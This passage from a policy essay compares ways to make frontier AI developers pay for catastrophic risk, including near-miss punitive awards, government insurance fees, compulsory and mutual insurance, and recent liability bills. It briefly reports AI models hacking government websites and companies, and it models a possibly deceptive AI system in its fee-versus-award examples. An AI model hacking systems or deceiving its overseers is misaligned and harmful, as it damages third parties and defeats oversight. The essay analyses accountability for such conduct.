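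Courts have long been more tolerant of penalties that a legislature sets in advance. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), which is unrelated to the tobacco case, a railway had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents and owed a $75 penalty under Arkansas law, about 114 times the loss. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty, reasoning that it punished the violation of a public law and did not have to be proportional to the passenger's loss. The Court also considered how many opportunities railways had to overcharge people, which is similar to the argument for a detection multiplier. But Arkansas had limited the penalty to between $50 and $300, and a formula that can produce $80 billion would give a defendant much more to challenge.

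### The liability proposals of 2026

Political support for AI liability grew quickly in the fall of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both favored holding developers financially responsible and argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But existing law is also the obstacle to a catastrophe-based award, so their position would not advance Weil's proposal.

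Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A plaintiff who proved recklessness under such a law might also meet the usual test for punitive damages, but *Williams* and the single-digit ratio would still apply.

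On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the act would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. This is close to the strict liability that Weil wants. The patients in the drug trial could win more easily, which would raise q and so lower the award needed to cover a given N.

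The Future of Life Institute's model state bill covers only large disasters that have already happened. It would add civil penalties to the damages victims could win. Victims of a near miss could still sue under existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability for disasters of about the size that the model bill covers, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would then expect to pay less after a catastrophe it could partly afford, so a near-miss award would have to cover more unpaid harm.

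As their sponsors and the press have described them, none of these proposals would charge a developer for a catastrophe that did not happen. They mostly address who is liable and what the plaintiff must prove, whereas Weil's scheme also needs a new remedy. More bills are likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they are preparing legislation on company liability and independent testing of advanced systems.

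## Collecting for catastrophic risk before any harm occurs

A court can apply the detection multiplier only after a lawsuit begins, because nobody knows whom to charge until victims trace a leak to its source. With frontier AI, everyone already knows which few companies train the most capable systems, and a government could bill them before they launch anything. Delaying a charge for catastrophic risk until someone gets hurt therefore needs a defense separate from the argument for H/p.

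Charging in advance has two advantages over near-miss awards. For a developer with an N of $1 billion and a q of 20%, a fee of $1 billion covers the whole risk, while a near-miss award has to be $5 billion because the developer pays it only one time in five. The developer also owes the fee even if no near miss ever occurs.

An advance fee also reverses the effect of insolvency. A developer that can't afford a damages award pays only what it has, so insolvency lowers its bill. If the same developer can't afford a compulsory advance fee, it isn't allowed to start. For a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, N is $80 trillion, which no company could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban.

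### Trout's government insurer

Trout proposes a scheme of this kind in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Anyone training a model above a threshold of "effective compute", the amount of calculation used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, would have to join. Developers would pay a fee for each training run.

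A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, C. The government would regularly survey experts, including developers, to estimate the probability, r. Developers know the most about their systems but have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

Under this method, respondents give their own answers and predict how other people will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and the rest put it at 1 in 1,000,000, but the experts predicted on average that only 20% would choose the higher figure. Those who chose the higher figure earn the bonus because it was 1.5 times as common as predicted.

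The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that belief to be more common than other people realize, so reporting it honestly seems to be the best strategy. In theory, this holds as long as enough of the other respondents are honest.

A developer might still gain more from a lower fee than from a survey bonus. Trout suggests making the bonuses very large, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. With the second option, developers could cut their fees only by agreeing to help each other, and each would be tempted to raise its rivals' fees instead. This could lead them to exaggerate, so Trout's plan also needs independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

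The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add to developers' contributions under a formula called quadratic financing, which favors projects with many contributors. The standard version gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing.

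Trout argues that governments already bear much of the risk of large disasters, because they can't credibly promise to withhold help from victims or let a critical industry fail. Charging for that risk in advance reduces the government's exposure. Trout concedes in a footnote that this financial reason doesn't apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof too.

The fee can still deter a developer from risking extinction, because the developer pays before the disaster. But it is then a tax rather than an insurance premium. Trout accepts this description, calling the scheme "from another angle, a Pigouvian tax", which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people.

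### Taxing the right thing

Weil campaigned for a carbon tax before working on AI, but he doubts that a tax would work as well for AI risk. In the AXRP interview, he pointed out that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He wants to tax misalignment, but nobody can yet measure it reliably before launch.

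This is a serious problem for a fee based on effective compute. The access controls from the drug-trial example cost $300 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm, but they don't change how much compute the developer used, so they wouldn't reduce a fee that depends only on compute.

Suppose instead that the government sets the fee by the average risk of five similar developers, each with an N of $1 billion. If one of them installs the access controls, the average falls to $900 million. That developer saves $100 million, which is too little to justify the cost. Its four rivals also save $100 million each, without installing the controls.

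Trout mentions individualized fees. If the experts assessed each developer's precautions separately, the developer would save the full $500 million. But the experts would have to know a lot about each system, and Trout claims as an advantage of the survey that the government wouldn't have to rely heavily on inspections.

A fee for each training run also comes too early to influence the decision to launch. Suppose a developer pays a $1 billion fee to cover a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, then estimates from tests that the chance is 1 in 1,000. Launching would create $10 billion of expected harm, but the developer has already paid the fee and gets no refund if it shelves the system. A second charge at launch would correct this.

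### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent for charging in advance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to buy insurance up to the limit. The public bore most of the risk of harm beyond that limit. The government also charged operators for indemnity, its promise to cover claims against them.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* criticizes the government for setting those fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely. Nuclear power therefore shows that a government can make a dangerous industry pay in advance, but not that it can price the risk.

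*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar system for the part of AI risk that private insurers could cover. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Victims could sue only the developer, not the other companies involved.

A limit on liability need not weaken deterrence, because a developer's assets already limit what it can lose. If the legal limit is well above those assets and the developer has to insure up to it, the developer has a stronger financial incentive to be safe than before. Trout doubted that a limit much above $200 billion would lead to more care, and expected it mainly to reduce the amount of AI development.

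A $200 billion limit leaves most of N uncharged. For a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the developer or its insurer would expect to pay $20 million, or 2% of the expected harm, even if the courts survived. Trout would leave the rest to the government insurer.

Weil rejected Price-Anderson as a model in his 2024 commentary. He thought the model made sense only for someone who sees liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

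### Compulsory and mutual insurance

Weil himself would collect in advance through compulsory liability insurance that scales with a system's capabilities. In the AXRP interview, he suggested that a regulator estimate the most harm a system could do and require the developer to carry that much coverage. The developer could launch the system if it found an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford. The insurer, as the more cautious party, would then have a say in whether the system launches.

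In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) contrasts this with bills under which developers would hire licensed auditors. An auditor that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. Insurers would base premiums on a model's training compute, its safety tests and how the developer uses it, and would charge more when the evidence was limited. They would reassess the risk for each new frontier training run.

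The premium can reflect only what the insurer might have to pay. If the developer isn't liable for a harm, neither is its insurer. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) commented in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. The insurer's funds are also limited. A $20 billion policy against the same $10 trillion catastrophe has a fair price of $2 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. The fair price is zero if no court would be left to enforce the policy.

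Weil accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums, because insurers are judgment-proof too. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For the largest catastrophes, he points to other tools, including government backstops and his near-miss awards. He also argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that reduce catastrophic risk, so he expects the elasticity in his formula to be high. Containment may reduce both, but an insurer worried about injured patients would also welcome the message filter, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

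Insurers might also refuse to sell enough cover. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance for emerging AI risks as its litigation might require. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, "that is the system working." This is persuasive when the premium is high because the developer is careless, but less so when insurers have too little data to tell careful developers from careless ones.

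Trout proposed a narrower requirement in 2025. It would lead to a single specialist insurer, covering a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, which is an insurer that it owns itself and that covers nobody else. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.)

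*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) suggests that a mutual could enforce safety standards, review its members' accidents and pool their research. The nuclear operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, similarly requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout's nuclear paper describes how a utility once did not act on that body's warnings, so the body took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the firing of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

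Developers in a mutual would have the expertise to judge each other's systems and would lose money if they judged badly. But the money at stake would be small compared with the losses from the worst catastrophes. If five developers put in $20 billion each, the mutual could pay only 1% of a $10 trillion loss, and it would have little more reason than an ordinary insurer to charge for the other 99%.

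*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) recommends catastrophe bonds for extreme AI risks. These bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put up the money in advance, earn interest, and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate gives a rough idea of how likely investors think the disaster is, but not for extinction, because investors would be no better off holding a safer bond if everyone died.

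### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes. Insurers already do this for terrorism. Under a federal program created after the September 11 attacks, the government shares their losses from very large attacks. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers in the program must estimate what it would cost.

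In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. Insurers estimate property damage and other losses, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year on the whole terrorism program.

An AI version would help to estimate C but not r, because the insurers assume that the disaster happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate both the likelihood and the cost of each. Repeating this would gradually increase the number of catastrophes that have an estimated probability.

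Neither exercise would charge developers anything, though the results could help set a fee or premium, or inform a jury. They would help most with disasters that resemble losses insurers already understand, such as a long cloud outage, and less with human extinction, because underwriters have no special expertise in estimating its probability.

The terrorism program is a poor model for collecting the money. After an attack, the Treasury recovers some of its costs through a surcharge on later insurance premiums. The surcharge spreads the cost across policyholders instead of charging whoever created the risk, and it works only if there is still an insurance market. The program does have broad political support. The House voted 373 to 15 to extend it, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in September (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*).

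### Trout's four objections to waiting

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* gives four reasons for preferring an advance fee to Weil's near-miss award. Weil has addressed most of them, though in reply to other people.

The first is legal novelty. Trout thinks the award might violate the Due Process Clause and would require a major change across tort law. Weil proposes that legislatures adopt it. But a legislature could also enact a fee, which would avoid the law of punitive damages entirely, including the need to prove malice and the limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Other parts of Trout's plan are also untried, and the paper calls for more tests of both the survey method and the funding formula.

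Trout also expects few harms to correlate with uninsurable risks. Weil partly shares this worry and accepts that catastrophes not preceded by near misses need another policy. An advance fee has a clear advantage for such catastrophes.

The third objection is that courts would make erratic estimates and fail to use all the available information. Weil replies that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, and that a fee or a regulation needs an estimate of the risk too. A jury also makes its estimate after a system has failed, so it can use information about the failure that nobody had in advance.

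It may seem odd that this information would help, since Weil wants juries to judge the risk as it stood at launch. The earlier example of a possibly deceptive system shows how it can. Only a deceptive system could cause a near miss or a catastrophe, so the correct award was $20 billion however likely deception was. The correct fee depends on that likelihood:

| Chance that the system is deceptive | Correct advance fee | Near-miss probability | Correct award | Expected payment under the award |
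|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | 15% | $20 billion | $3 billion |

A government that can't tell these two developers apart will charge them the same fee. Under the award, the riskier one pays three times as much in expectation, and the court never has to find out which one is riskier. This is a good reason to wait for a near miss, because each developer can act on what it knows about its own system without disclosing it.

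The advantage depends on near misses and catastrophes coming from the same flaw. The court still has to estimate how often a deceptive system causes a catastrophe. The case also has to reveal what went wrong, and Dattani and his coauthors object that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, not in expert investigations.

Trout's last objection is that developers learn little from the award about what to fix, so they may prefer to invest in lawyers. With a fee, they could see from the survey questions which disasters worried the government. Weil sees an advantage in leaving developers to work out the precautions, because he doubts that a government knows which ones are needed. A fee wouldn't end wasteful spending either, since a developer could lobby the agency that chooses the questions and puts a cost on each disaster.

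Overconfident developers may ignore a damages award they never expect to pay, so an upfront fee has a stronger effect on them. Trout's nuclear paper argues that this matters because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. But a mistake in the expert survey affects every developer. If the estimate is ten times too high, the whole industry pays ten times too much, whereas different juries may err in different directions.

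### Three tests

The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Does payment depend on a near miss? | Can the charge for catastrophic risk be collected? | Who estimates the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss award | Yes | Up to what the developer can pay after the near miss | A jury, after hearing experts |
| Government insurance fee or risk tax | No | Yes, because a developer that doesn't pay can't proceed | An agency and the experts it surveys |
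| Compulsory private insurance | No | Only for losses the insurer could pay | The insurer |
| Mutual insurance | No | Only for losses the members could pay together | The developers, through their mutual |

The fee does best on the first two tests, at least when the government can collect it from the developer. A company that trains its system abroad might avoid a fee on training runs, but it could still be sued if the system injured Americans. In *The limits of liability*, Weil notes that a judgment against the company would be hard to enforce if it had few assets in the United States.

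Insurers and mutuals do well on the third test because they lose money when their estimates are wrong. But they would lose nothing extra by misjudging the risk of extinction, so a jury or a government agency would have to make that estimate, and neither would lose money if it were wrong.

If a fee and an award cover the same risk, the court has to subtract the fee from N before dividing by q. Suppose both developers in the deception example have paid a $1 billion fee. The first has paid for all of its risk and should owe nothing after a near miss. The second still has $2 billion of risk to pay for, so its award should be $2 billion divided by 15%, or about $13.3 billion. Combining a fee with an award is therefore harder than using an award alone, because the court also has to know how likely each system was to be deceptive.

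Using each method for different routes to catastrophe avoids this. If a system's expected harm is $600 million from deception and $400 million from misuse that never leads to a near miss, the government could charge a $400 million fee for the misuse and leave the deception to the courts. If the chance of a deception case is 20%, the award would be $600 million divided by 0.2, or $3 billion. The developer would expect to pay $1 billion in total, and the court would not have to subtract the fee from the award.
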